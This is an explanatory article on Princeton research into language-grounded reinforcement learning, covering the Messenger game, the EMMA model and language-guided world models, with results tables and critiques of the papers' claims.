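# Karthik Narasimhan's Princeton work on language-grounded reinforcement learning: Messenger, EMMA and language-guided world models

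## What problem was Messenger built to pose?

Messenger is a simple computer game in which a software agent has to learn, by playing, what English words refer to. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced it as a research test. In each game, the agent receives a few sentences about the objects on a board. It must use them to work out which object holds a message, which one should receive it, and which ones to avoid. The agent isn't told which sentence describes which object.

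Karthik Narasimhan, whose Princeton group produced the game, joined the university's computer science department in 2018. Princeton's profile, *Karthik Narasimhan*, lists him as an associate professor. According to his own page, *Karthik R. Narasimhan*, he is on sabbatical and heads research at Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service. On an older Princeton homepage, he described his interest as systems that "acquire language understanding through interaction with their environment".

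### Learning from reward and learning from text

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formulation. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) and gives the agent a numerical reward R(s, a, s′). The agent chooses actions according to its policy π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

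Agents trained by reinforcement learning may need millions or billions of steps, and they often fail on a task only slightly different from the one they practised. Text could help by describing the environment's dynamics, meaning how the objects in it (the entities) move and what happens when the agent meets them. An agent that understood "scorpions are fast" would not have to learn this by trial and error. But the agent can use the sentence only if it can connect "scorpion" with an object on the screen and "fast" with a way of moving, which is called grounding.

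"Scorpions are fast" also differs in kind from "go to the door on the far side of the room". The second is an instruction, while the first describes how the world works and leaves the decision to the agent. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compared instructions with descriptions in a simulated mushroom hunt. There are nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch offers three. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, and a description gives the value of one feature, such as blue being worth −2. If the named mushroom is missing from the next patch, the listener can only choose at random, but a listener who knows the value of blue can use it in any patch. Instructions worked best when the listener had a single choice to make, and descriptions overtook them as the number of choices grew. This is a good reason to give descriptions to an agent that will be acting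 alone. The support is limited, though, because the descriptions concerned rewards and not movement, and Sumers and colleagues assumed that speaker and listener already agreed on what the words meant.

### What earlier agents got for free

The idea of giving a game-playing agent the manual predates Messenger by a decade. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, built an agent for the strategy game Civilization II and gave it the official manual, which has 2,083 sentences. Much of the manual's useful content is advice, such as to found cities on grassland with a river. At every turn, the agent simulated 500 short continuations of the game. A neural network picked the sentence most relevant to the situation, labelled its words as describing an action, a state or neither, and used the result to estimate how good each action was.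 The agent's only feedback was the game score, from which it could learn to associate the word "river" with map squares that had rivers.

The agent with the manual won 65.4% of full-length games against the game's built-in opponent, while the best version without text won 31.5%. (The researchers' earlier papers reported higher figures because a bug crashed the game more often when the agent was losing.) Some of that advantage had little to do with reading. In a shorter test, limited to 100 turns, the agent won 53.7% of games with the real manual, 40.3% with a manual whose words were shuffled, and 26.1% with no text, so about half of the gain remained after shuffling. The agent also had some help with grounding, because 135 words in the manual matched labels inside the game, but removing that help lowered its win rate by less than five percentage points. The experiment could not test whether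 its learning would carry over to another game, since the agent played only Civilization II and relearned everything from scratch at each turn.

In *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola next aimed to help agents carry what they learned from one game to another. They replaced advice about what to do with descriptions of how things in the game behave, such as "Red bat that moves horizontally, left to right". An agent that has learned what this means for a bat can apply it to a car in a different game, whatever the aim of that game is. Advice such as "Move towards the wooden door" helps only in games with a wooden door to reach.

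They asked crowdworkers to watch videos of simple grid games and describe the entities, then trained an agent on one group of games and continued training it on another. When the agent moved from *Bomberman* to *Boulderchase*, two games of dodging enemies on the way to an exit, its average reward was 11.17 with text, compared with 9.84 for the same kind of planning network without it. The agent with text was furthest ahead at the beginning (5.37 against 3.77 over the first 50,000 steps), but the agent without text had caught up by the time learning levelled off.

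This agent never had to work out which entity a description referred to. Each sentence came already attached to its entity, and the program joined the sentence's numerical representation to that of the symbol in the same grid cell. The agent still had to learn what "moves up and down" implied for its own play.

*RTFM*, short for Read to Fight Monsters (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019), made the reading much harder. Its rules change with every episode. In one game the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The agent has to find in a document that goblins belong to that order, see that the goblin on the board is a fire goblin, find that "fanatical" weapons beat fire, and pick up the fanatical sword before attacking. It also has to avoid a poison bat, which is there as a distraction. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. No combination of monster, team, weapon type and element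 appears in both training and evaluation, so memorising the training rules doesn't help. On the simplest version, the model that Zhong and colleagues designed for the task won 83% of games with rules not seen in training, against 49% for the best earlier model.

RTFM also gives the agent the basic link between things and words, though less visibly. Each cell of the agent's grid contains text rather than a picture, so the goblin's cell holds the word "goblin", which the document also uses, and the program turns both into the same vector. Matching the goblin to its description is then close to matching a string with itself.

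Hanjie and colleagues write M for the map from each description to the entity it describes. In the 2017 work the agent was given M, and in RTFM it could infer M almost entirely by matching spellings. In Messenger the agent must learn M from rewards alone while learning a policy π(a|o, Z), where o is its observation of the board and Z is the manual.

### The rules of Messenger

The board is a 10 × 10 grid. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and it interacts with an entity by landing on the same cell. There are twelve entities: bird, dog, fish, scientist, queen, thief, airplane, robot, ship, mage, sword and orb. The agent sees each as a symbol with no connection to any English word. In a given game, each entity has the role of enemy, message or goal, and it chases the agent, flees from it or stands still.

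Picking up the message earns 0.5 and delivering it to the goal earns 1. Touching an enemy, reaching the goal without the message, or running out of time ends the game with a reward of −1. The roles change from game to game, so two games can look identical on the board but require opposite behaviour, and the agent can tell them apart only from the manual.

Messenger is easier than RTFM in one respect, because it has no weapons, teams or elements to reason about. Hanjie and colleagues considered extending RTFM but decided against it, partly because its long chains of reasoning would have made it even harder to learn the words from scratch.

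The researchers collected the manuals' sentences in two rounds on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers in the first round wrote 82 sentence templates with blanks for the entity, its role and an adjective. The researchers filled the blanks with synonyms, and workers in the second round paraphrased the results, often replacing the synonyms with their own. The airplane, for example, is also called a jet, an airliner and a flying machine, and the agent must distinguish these from "winged creature", which means the bird. The collection has 5,316 descriptions and a vocabulary of 1,125 words. The researchers left in typing errors, such as "plan" for "plane".

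Messenger's text is far more varied than that of RTFM, which has 32 templates and a single name for each monster. It is still narrow compared with a real manual, such as the one for Civilization II, which has 3,638 distinct words. Because the workers were paraphrasing prompts, the sentences vary much more in wording than in content. They always give an entity and its role, and usually how it moves.

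The game comes in three stages:

- **Stage 1.** Three entities, one in each role, stand still two steps from the agent. The agent starts with the message in a fifth of games and without it in the rest. It has four steps to touch the right entity, for a reward of 1; anything else brings −1.
- **Stage 2.** The entities can now move, at half the agent's speed, and the agent always starts without the message. Every training game has one chaser, one fleer and one entity that stands still. Test games can have any mixture. The limit is 64 steps.
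- **Stage 3.** Two more entities join the board. They are copies of the message and goal entities, but both are enemies, and only their movement gives them away. The manual has six sentences for five entities, because one sentence is a decoy. The limit is 128 steps.

One stage 3 game from the paper shows what this asks of an agent. The board has a dog, two identical thieves and two identical mages, and the six sentences of the manual boil down to this:

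| Sentence | Word used | Entity | Movement | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mongrel | dog | still | enemy |
| 2 | crook | thief | approaching | message |
| 3 | wizard | mage | fleeing | goal |
| 4 | mugger | thief | fleeing | enemy |
| 5 | mage | mage | still | enemy |
| 6 | canine | dog | fleeing | goal |

The agent needs the message first. According to sentence 2, a crook has it. "Crook" and "mugger" both refer to the thief symbol, which appears twice. The thief with the message is the one coming closer, so here the agent should let itself be caught, and a habit of running from anything that chases it would be a mistake.

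Next the agent has to identify the goal. Sentences 3 and 6 each describe a goal, but the only dog on the board is standing still, so sentence 6 matches nothing there and the goal must be a mage. The two mages look identical on the opening screen. The agent has to watch them over several steps and judge their positions relative to its own, since fleeing means moving away from the agent. One mage backs off as the agent comes near, which fits sentence 3, so it is the goal. The other stays where it is, which fits sentence 5, and touching it loses the game. The agent moves twice as fast as the fleeing mage, so it can catch it.

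### Closing off the shortcuts

An agent might do well at such a game without learning much from its own actions. Hanjie and colleagues designed the training games to prevent this in two ways.

One shortcut is to count which words accompany which symbols. If the airplane appears in many games, each time with different companions, its symbol will eventually be the only one present whenever the manual mentions an aircraft. A program could then match the two without making a move. Counting fails if the mage, sword and orb only ever appear together, because every word in their manuals turns up equally often with all three symbols. The agent then has to touch a symbol and compare the result with the manual. If it receives the message, and the mage has the message according to the manual, that symbol must be the mage.

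The researchers therefore divided the entities into three sub-worlds and never mixed entities from different sub-worlds in training. The fantasy entities (mage, sword, orb) always appear as a trio, and so do the natural ones (dog, bird, fish). The other six entities, which form the human sub-world, appear in varying combinations. The game with the dog, thieves and mages crosses all three sub-worlds, so an agent could meet it only after training. Counting is impossible for the six entities in the trios but still possible for the six human ones, which supply 40 of the 44 training games. To give the agent enough practice with the trios, the researchers drew a quarter of its training episodes from the four games that feature them.

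The other shortcut is memorising roles. An agent might learn that a certain symbol tends to be the goal and head for it without consulting the manual. The 44 training games are separate from the 32 validation games, which the researchers used to decide which version of a trained model to keep, and the 32 test games. An entity that is the message or the goal in any validation or test game never has that role in training. Enemies are exempt, so an entity that was an enemy in training can be one again in the test. When a mage is the goal in a test game, the agent has met mages and goals before, but never a mage as the goal, and it must use the text to connect the two. Handling new combinations of familiar parts in this way is called compositional generalization. The sentences are new as well, since the researchers trained on 2,863 descriptions and kept another 1,227 for validation and 1,226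 for testing.

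## How does EMMA match words to things, and how well did it play?

Hanjie and colleagues built a neural network called EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention) to play Messenger. For each entity on the board, EMMA weights the sentences in the manual by how well they match the entity's symbol. It then replaces the symbol with a blend of the sentences' contents and uses these blends to choose the agent's moves. EMMA won 85% of unseen games in stages 1 and 2, but only 10% in stage 3.

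### From manual to move

EMMA first passes the manual through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects what the word means in its context. Hanjie and colleagues froze BERT, so training on Messenger doesn't change it. Even before EMMA begins training, words with similar meanings, such as "jet" and "airliner", tend to have similar vectors. But BERT wasn't trained on Messenger's symbols, so its vectors don't connect either word to the symbol for the airplane.

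EMMA computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the word vectors of each sentence. It uses the key to match the sentence to an entity, and the value holds the content it passes on when the two match. Each is a weighted average of the word vectors after a learned transformation, with separate weights for the key and the value. In a sentence about a mongrel that is an enemy, the key can draw mostly on "mongrel" and the value mostly on "enemy".

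Each entity symbol has a vector of its own, the query, which training also has to learn. To compare symbol and sentence, EMMA takes the dot product of the query q and the key kᵢ of sentence i, and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

γᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

The entity's new representation is the average of the value vectors under these weights:

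x = γ₁v₁ + γ₂v₂ + … + γₘvₘ

Suppose a manual has three sentences, which describe a mage as the goal, a ship as the enemy and a dog as the message. If the scaled scores for the mage's symbol are 2, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the mage's representation is mostly "goal" with a little "enemy" and "message". If the first score were 5, its weight would be about 0.99. Before training, there is no reason for any sentence to score higher than the others for a given symbol, so the blends contain little information about which entity is which.

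EMMA puts each representation into the grid cell where its entity stands. The agent, which no sentence describes, has its own learned vector. EMMA stacks the grids from the three most recent observations, because a single grid shows where everything is but not how it is moving. A convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position on the grid, detects local patterns in the stack. Further layers turn the result into a probability for each of the agent's five actions.

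If the attention step has worked, the layers after it receive something close to "goal, three cells to the left", whether the goal is a mage or a ship. They receive no separate record of the entity's symbol. EMMA can therefore handle a game in which the mage is the goal for the first time. It has already learned to approach goals and avoid enemies in games with other entities in those roles, and it has learned which words go with the mage's symbol in games where the mage had a different role.

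### Learning the match from reward

Hanjie and colleagues trained all of EMMA except BERT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, without labels for the correct attention weights. PPO lets the agent play, compares the rewards that followed its actions with the predicted rewards, and makes actions that did better than predicted more likely. It also limits how far the policy can change in one update, since a large change based on a few lucky games could undo earlier learning.

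These updates can adjust the attention because every step from the keys and queries to the action probabilities is differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in any number would alter the output. Suppose the agent delivers the message to the mage and receives an unexpected reward. PPO will make the moves that led there more likely. It can do this by raising the weight that the mage's symbol gives to the sentence about a goal, which brings the mage's query closer to the key of a sentence containing a word such as "wizard". A single game could just as well reinforce a wrong match, but the roles change over many games, and the match that keeps leading to reward is the one between the mage's symbol and words for a mage.

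### The results

Hanjie and colleagues compared EMMA with several other models on games that none of them had seen in training. One was txt2π, which Zhong and colleagues had designed for RTFM. Another set its attention weights by counting how often each word appeared in the manual when each symbol was on the board. A third was given the true links between entities and sentences, so it only had to learn to play. Expert human players also took the test.

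| Player | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Word-counting model | 66% | 41% | 2.7% |
| txt2π | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Model with the true links | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Expert humans | 98% | 98% | 84% |

The paper's abstract reports that EMMA's win rate was 40% higher than the baselines'. That figure fits stage 2, where EMMA finished 44 percentage points ahead of the word-counting model. Its lead was 19 points in stage 1 and about seven in stage 3.

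Comparing EMMA with the model that was given the true links shows how much EMMA lost by having to find them itself. In stage 2 the difference was only two points, so by then EMMA's matching was nearly as useful as perfect matching. Most of EMMA's losses in that stage probably had more to do with playing than with reading. A test game might have three chasers, which no training game had, and that makes the board harder to cross even for an agent that knows every role.

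The stage 1 result for txt2π is too low to be explained by guessing, since an agent that walked up to one of the three entities at random would win about a third of the games. A likely explanation is that the model memorised which symbols were usually the message or the goal. That would make it do much worse than guessing, because the test gives those roles to entities that never had them in training. However, an agent that ran out of time would also score badly.

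The human scores aren't directly comparable with EMMA's, because the players saw the entities' names instead of arbitrary symbols. They could connect "crook" with a thief because they knew English, while EMMA had to learn such connections by playing. Their scores do show that someone who understands the words can win the games. This matters most in stage 3, where the players still had to watch the entities move to tell the real message and goal from their lookalikes, and won 84% of the time.

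### What playing adds to counting

The word-counting model did fairly well in stage 1, so some of Messenger's vocabulary can evidently be learned without acting. Its results on the stage 2 training games show that this part is the words for the six human entities. The model won 85% of games with those entities, where counting is possible, but only 22% of games with the natural and fantasy trios, where it isn't.

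EMMA could learn the trios too, because its rewards depended on what the agent touched. It won 95% of all the stage 2 training games. Its 85% win rate on the test games is better evidence that it learned the trios, because those games mix entities from the trios with the others, and an agent that couldn't tell the trio symbols apart would often go to the wrong one. The contrast supports the main claim of Hanjie and colleagues, that an agent can learn what words refer to from the consequences of its actions. The evidence covers a dozen nouns and their synonyms, and the knowledge that the synonyms belong together came from BERT.

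### Changing the text

Hanjie and colleagues also tested EMMA on manuals containing synonyms that had not appeared in training. It won 75% of games, ten points below its usual score. The drop was probably so small because of BERT. If the vectors for a new word and a familiar one are close, the keys produced from them will also be close, and the same symbol will match both.

Deleting a sentence did far more damage, lowering the win rate to 33%. A person with two of the three sentences could often work out the third role by elimination. EMMA has no step for this, and the softmax makes the problem worse because its weights must add up to 1 even if no remaining sentence fits. In the mage example, removing the first sentence leaves two sentences that each score 0 and so each get a weight of 0.5. EMMA then represents the mage, which is the goal, as half enemy and half message.

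With negated descriptions, EMMA won 59% of games on average, with a spread of 33 points across training runs. Some runs must have done reasonably well and others poorly, so the average is a weak guide to what EMMA can do in general. The architecture gives negation no special treatment. Since a value is a weighted average of word vectors, the "not" in "not an enemy" can affect it only through its own vector or through whatever BERT has already added to the vector for "enemy".

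### Why stage 3 was so much harder

In stage 3, the model with the true links still won 80% of games, so EMMA's trouble was in matching words to things, not in avoiding two more enemies. The new combinations in the test can't explain most of that trouble, because EMMA won only 22% of its stage 3 training games.

Hanjie and colleagues found that EMMA could pick out the sentences that named the right kind of entity, but could not use movement to choose among those sentences. This is because the query in EMMA's formula depends only on the entity's symbol, so two entities with the same symbol have the same query, weights and representation, even if they move differently.

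In the game with the dog, two thieves and two mages, one sentence describes an approaching crook with the message and another describes a fleeing mugger who is an enemy. Suppose EMMA has learned the words well, so the thief symbol scores 2 on both sentences and 0 on the other four. Those two sentences each get a weight of about 0.39, and the others about 0.05. Both thieves then have the same representation in the grid, an even mixture of message and enemy.

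The later layers do receive three successive boards, from which they could in principle detect which thief is approaching, but by then the attention has already added the two sentences together. If a value vector stores role and movement as separate components, "approaching message" plus "fleeing enemy" gives the same sum as "fleeing message" plus "approaching enemy", so the sum doesn't preserve which role goes with which movement. A network could learn values that preserve the pairing, but only from rewards that it seldom receives. Three boards also cover only two steps, during which an entity moving at half the agent's speed will move about once.

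Stage 2 gives EMMA little practice at any of this. Its three entities are all different, so names are enough to match each one to its sentence. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) points out that the agent doesn't have to compare the movement in a description with the movement on the board. An agent can win 85% of stage 2 games without knowing which way a "fleeing" entity goes. The 2021 paper therefore has weaker evidence for grounding language to the "dynamics" in its title than to the "entities".

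In their own model, Nguyen and Lee added each entity's movement history to the query. At every step, they compute the dot product of two vectors of length 1, one pointing from the agent to the entity and the other in the direction the entity has just moved. The result is 1 if the entity is moving straight away from the agent and −1 if it is moving straight towards it. Two thieves that move differently then have different queries, so the attention can assign them to different sentences before any blending.

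### Help from the easier stages

Hanjie and colleagues trained EMMA with a curriculum, starting stages 2 and 3 with the parameters it had learned on the previous stage. Words are much easier to learn in stage 1, because the first contact decides the game and there is little doubt about which action earned the reward. In stage 2, a win takes two correct contacts in the right order, perhaps after dozens of steps.

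Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals*, objected to this dependence. They reported that EMMA learned nothing useful on Messenger's harder stages without the curriculum, though Nguyen and Lee list a later result of 45% on stage 2 for EMMA trained without it. Either way, relying on a curriculum is a practical problem because someone has to be able to make simpler versions of the environment. That is easy with a grid game but may be impossible when the researchers don't control the environment.

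Wang and colleagues also took the collapse in stage 3 as a sign that EMMA had learned to link words to entities in stage 1. Nothing moves in stage 1, so an agent can't learn there what "approaching" or "fleeing" looks like. Their interpretation fits the results, but the training scores alone can't separate the effect of the curriculum from the effect of a query that omits movement.

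## Can people steer an agent by describing its world?

EMMA used the manual to choose its moves directly. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) instead gave the manual to a learned simulator of the game, where an agent could practise before playing. A person could then try to change the agent's behaviour by describing how its surroundings work and letting it practise again. In the hardest test, agents that practised in a simulator with the manual scored much higher than agents whose simulator had no text. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could steer an agent this way.

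### One model behind many tasks

A world model is a learned simulator. It takes the current state s of the environment and an action a, and predicts the next state s′, the reward r and a signal d for whether the episode ends. An agent can try out actions in the simulator and train its policy on the predicted results, so it makes many of its mistakes there instead of in the environment itself. EMMA was model-free, meaning it had no such simulator.

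Zhang and colleagues argue that a world model lets people change more of an agent's behaviour with fewer words. Their example is a cleaning robot that is told "the floor is slippery". Suppose the robot has separate policies for carrying plates, moving chairs and emptying bins. If it trains all three in the same world model, one correction to the model's predictions about the floor will affect all three. A model-free robot has no shared model to correct, so it would need new experience or feedback for each task. The robot with the world model still has to practise again after the correction, but it can do that in the model, without crossing the real floor.

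Most world models can't use such a remark, because they learn only from observations. Suppose the ferry is the enemy in a new game of Messenger. To convey this to the model, someone would have to let the agent run into the ferry or draw a series of boards in which it does. If the ferry was always harmless in earlier games, those games could even mislead the model. A language-guided world model (LWM) also takes the manual ℓ as input, predicting s′, r and d from it and the history of the game.

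The paper's subtitle is *A Model-Based Approach to AI Control*, where "control" means steering. In AI safety research, "AI control" often means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators, a problem Zhang and colleagues don't address.

Their experiments could not test the most attractive part of the argument, that one description can improve several policies at once. The agents had only one task, which was to deliver the message. EMMA also shows that a model-free agent can respond to a new manual without retraining, as long as it has learned to read that kind of text.

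### Words about actions, rewards and the world

People can influence a household robot with at least three kinds of sentence. "Stay out of the kitchen" concerns its policy, since it names the behaviour someone wants. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", an example from *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), concerns its reward, and the robot has to work out what to do about it. "The kitchen floor is slippery" describes the world without expressing a wish. A robot with a good world model might respond by slowing down when it carries plates and taking another route when it is in a hurry.

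Sumers and colleagues, including Narasimhan, studied the second kind of sentence in a two-player game. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes without seeing their values. The other could see the values and afterwards typed whatever feedback they liked. The researchers then built programs to take the first player's place. These programs treated a shape's value as the sum of weights for its features, such as yellow or square, and estimated the weights from how positive each message was and which features it concerned. "I think Yellow is bad" concerns yellow, "Good job" concerns the features of whatever the robot has just collected, and "Top left would have been better" concerns the features of the shapes in that corner.

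The researchers recruited 148 people to teach the programs live. The best program averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. It did better than a more literal version (34.7%) because it accounted for what people leave out. It treated a bare mention of "pink circles" as a recommendation, and it gradually lowered the weights of features that nobody mentioned.

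Knowing that yellow is bad doesn't help anyone predict where a yellow object will go next. Sumers and colleagues expected to extend their method to cases where people teach both rewards and how an environment changes. Messenger's manuals already contain both kinds of information, since "enemy" implies a reward and "fleeing" describes movement.

Instructions remain common in research on world models. *Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 datasets from navigation, robotics, video games and driving into a benchmark with 428,961 instructions, such as "pass the parked van, then stop at the white door". Its agent generates 128 possible paths, shortlists eight, produces a video of what would happen on each, and follows the one that best fits the instruction. Like the agent that Zhang and colleagues imagine, it examines plans before acting, and its scenes are far more realistic than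 Messenger's. But the instructions describe the route someone wants, so a person can't use them to correct how the simulator models the van or the road.

### Three kinds of new game

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Messenger-WM to test whether a world model had understood a description. They based it on stage 2 of Messenger, which has three entities and no lookalikes. The training data consist of about 101,000 recorded playthroughs of 1,536 games. Five simple programs produced them: one tried to win, one fetched the message, one kept away from the enemy and the goal, one ran at the enemy, and one moved at random. Competent play alone would give a model few chances to learn what enemies do.

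The benchmark has three test settings. In NewCombo, the easiest, each entity has a role and a movement that it also had in training, but the model hasn't seen the trio of entities together. In NewAttr, the trio is familiar, but each entity has a new role, a new movement or both. For example, a mage that was never an enemy in training might now be one. NewAll combines the two changes. The test sentences are new in all three.

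A model without text can do fairly well in NewCombo by memorizing how each entity usually behaves. In the other two settings, relying on those memorized behaviors leads to errors. Messenger-WM is therefore a useful response to the criticism in *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, that compositional generalization is "frequently claimed but rarely demonstrated rigorously".

The benchmark also tests whether a model understands the words for movement, which EMMA's win rates could not show. In stage 2, an agent can match entities to sentences by name alone, so it can win without understanding those words. But a simulator that doesn't understand them will keep putting entities in the wrong cell.

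### Turning a game into a sequence

EMMA-LWM, the model that Zhang and colleagues designed for this test, is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It predicts the next piece of a game as a language model predicts the next piece of a text. The researchers turned each step of the game into a sequence of tokens, each standing for one item of information. An entity takes three tokens, for its identity, row and column. Three more record the agent's last action, the reward and whether the game has ended. A step with C entities therefore takes 3C + 3 tokens, or 12 for three entities.

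A variant of EMMA's attention extracts a vector z for each entity from the sentence in the manual that names it. The model adds z to the entity's identity vector i, so the identity token becomes i + z. In a game where the mage is a fleeing goal, the mage's identity token encodes "fleeing" and "goal" at every step, next to the tokens for the mage's position. The part of the network that predicts the game receives no other information from the manual.

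A standard Transformer can attend to every word of the manual at every step, and it has to learn which words matter for which entity. EMMA-LWM is more constrained because its designers built in the assumption that each entity has its own sentence. Like the original EMMA, it can't distinguish entities that look the same, but Messenger-WM has no such entities.

During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. −log p is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 0.69 when p = 0.5. Even a perfect model can't reach zero loss because Messenger is partly random.

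### What the model learned from the manual

Zhang and colleagues compared EMMA-LWM with four other world models. The first was the same network without the manual, and the second was a standard Transformer. In the third, ChatGPT identified the entity in each sentence, so the network only had to learn the rest. The fourth was an "oracle" that received each sentence in a standard form, such as "mage fleeing goal".

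Besides the loss, they measured how well each model could simulate an entire game. They gave it the opening board and the agent's actions from a recorded game, and let it predict everything else. The distance error is the average difference between the real and the predicted distance from the agent to an entity. Reward precision is the share of predicted non-zero rewards that were correct. The results for NewAll were:

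| World model | Loss | Distance error | Reward precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.187 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| Standard Transformer | 0.157 | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT parsing | 0.155 | 2.89 | 0.25 |
| EMMA-LWM | 0.128 | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| Oracle | 0.117 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The distance errors are the best evidence so far that a model of this family can connect words for movement with the movements they describe. The opening board doesn't show which entities will chase or flee, and each entity in NewAll differs from its training games in role, movement or both, so EMMA-LWM could hardly have reduced the error from 3.00 to 1.29 without using the descriptions. It also predicted a game better after one step than the model without text did after a third of the game.

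The standard Transformer's average scores don't show how much its results varied with the random seed. In some training runs it did as well as EMMA-LWM, and in others it did as badly as the model without text. A general-purpose architecture can therefore learn to read these manuals, and EMMA-LWM's special attention mainly makes that learning reliable.

The ChatGPT result is harder to interpret. The May 2023 version named all three entities correctly in 88% of the NewAll test games, so its mistakes can't explain why the distance error was almost as large as that of the model without text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to find names and attributes together may be easier than learning the attributes alone. They also asked ChatGPT for each entity's role and movement, but the world model used only its answers about identity. With all three answers, the system would have resembled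 the oracle, apart from ChatGPT's mistakes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how useful a language model could be for this job, especially since such models have improved so much since then.

### Rehearsing a plan before acting

The researchers had in mind an agent that would use such a model to imagine how it would carry out its task in an unfamiliar place, then show this plan to a person. The person could correct the actions or describe something about the world that the agent had got wrong. The agent would then revise the plan before doing anything that might cause damage.

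The researchers simulated this with an untrained agent that could practise only inside a world model. An expert corrected its actions in one of two ways. In the step-by-step version, the agent played a game inside the world model and the expert supplied the right move in each situation. In the other version, the expert demonstrated whole games, and the agent imitated those with the highest reward according to the world model. The agent then played the real game 48 times. The researchers repeated this in 30 test games for each setting, although one appendix gives ten.

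Even good advice can be less useful if the world model is inaccurate. In one NewAll game, a whale carried the message and chased the agent. The model without text simulated the whale as an enemy and ended the imagined game as soon as the agent touched it. An agent training in that simulator would seldom practise the second half of the task, taking the message to the goal.

These are the average returns in NewAll, out of a possible 1.5:

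| World model | Step-by-step advice | Good demonstrations | Weaker demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Standard Transformer | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| ChatGPT parsing | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| EMMA-LWM | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Oracle | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

A win scores 1.5, and a loss scores −0.5 if the agent already has the message and −1 if it doesn't. An average of 0.62 therefore means the agent won between 56% and 65% of its games. By the same calculation, the agent without text won between 15% and 32%, and the oracle's agent between 71% and 76%.

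According to the paper's abstract, language feedback improved the agent's performance "by up to three times". In NewAll, the score rose from −0.21 to 0.62, and the figure may come from dividing 0.62 by 0.21 and ignoring the minus sign. The gain is large, but a ratio has no clear meaning when the starting score is below zero. In NewCombo, where both scores are positive, EMMA-LWM's agents scored at most about one and a half times as much as those without text.

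With the weaker demonstrations, EMMA-LWM's advantage over the ChatGPT version was too small to be meaningful, since the 95% interval around each score extended almost 0.2 on either side. Those intervals also leave out the variation between training runs. The researchers randomly picked one run of each world model for this experiment, and the standard Transformer's runs differed greatly, so another pick might have changed its score considerably.

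### How far this supports the safety claim

Nobody reviewed a plan in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although they present plan review as a way to make agents safer and easier to understand. The manual stood in for what a person might say about the world, and the agent had all of it before practice began. In the plan-review scenario, a person would instead look at a flawed plan and respond to the flaw. The results support a narrower claim, that an accurate description can replace some risky exploration. They don't show whether people can spot the mistake in an imagined plan or would know which sentence would fix it.

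The mistake could be hard to spot because the plan comes from the model that may be wrong. If the model misreads a sentence about an enemy, the plan will show the agent touching the enemy and carrying on unharmed. A reviewer would have to know the real situation well enough to see that this is false. Such errors would not be rare, since about three in ten of the non-zero rewards EMMA-LWM predicted in NewAll were wrong.

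The experts weren't people either. The one that gave step-by-step advice was a program that went straight for the message and then for the goal, with no strategy for avoiding the enemy. The paper calls it "near-optimal", but an agent that copied it perfectly would still lose some games, which may partly explain why even the oracle's agent stayed well below 1.5. The demonstrations came from neural networks that the researchers had trained at length on the real test games, which the learning agent never entered before its test. Nguyen and Lee object that expert demonstrations may not be available in practice, and their model later did better on Messenger-WM without any.

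The researchers also simplified the agent's input by giving EMMA-LWM a board already divided into entities, each with a known identity and position. They left the problem of extracting these from camera images to future work. They acknowledge that the model's performance is still lacking and that grid worlds "severely underrepresent the real world".

Plan review falls well short of "guaranteed safe AI", which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) introduced. That approach requires a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that can give a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification. EMMA-LWM provides only a basic world model. It can fairly be described as a "trained black-box world simulator", which is level 1 on the paper's scale for world models. Relying on human judges to decide what is safe is also level 1 on the paper's scale for specifications.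 Plan review has no verifier, so a person's approval would not guarantee anything about what the agent does next.

The British research agency ARIA has funded work towards such guarantees since 2024. In May 2026, Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to check powerful AI systems in this way had become less likely, and described a shift towards tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification. One part of the programme aims to let people and AI systems write world models together, moving between informal intentions and formal statements. A person could then read the system's interpretation of "the floor is slippery" and correct it, whereas EMMA-LWM stores its interpretation of a sentence as a vector that people can't read.

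## How have Messenger and the two models fared in later tests?

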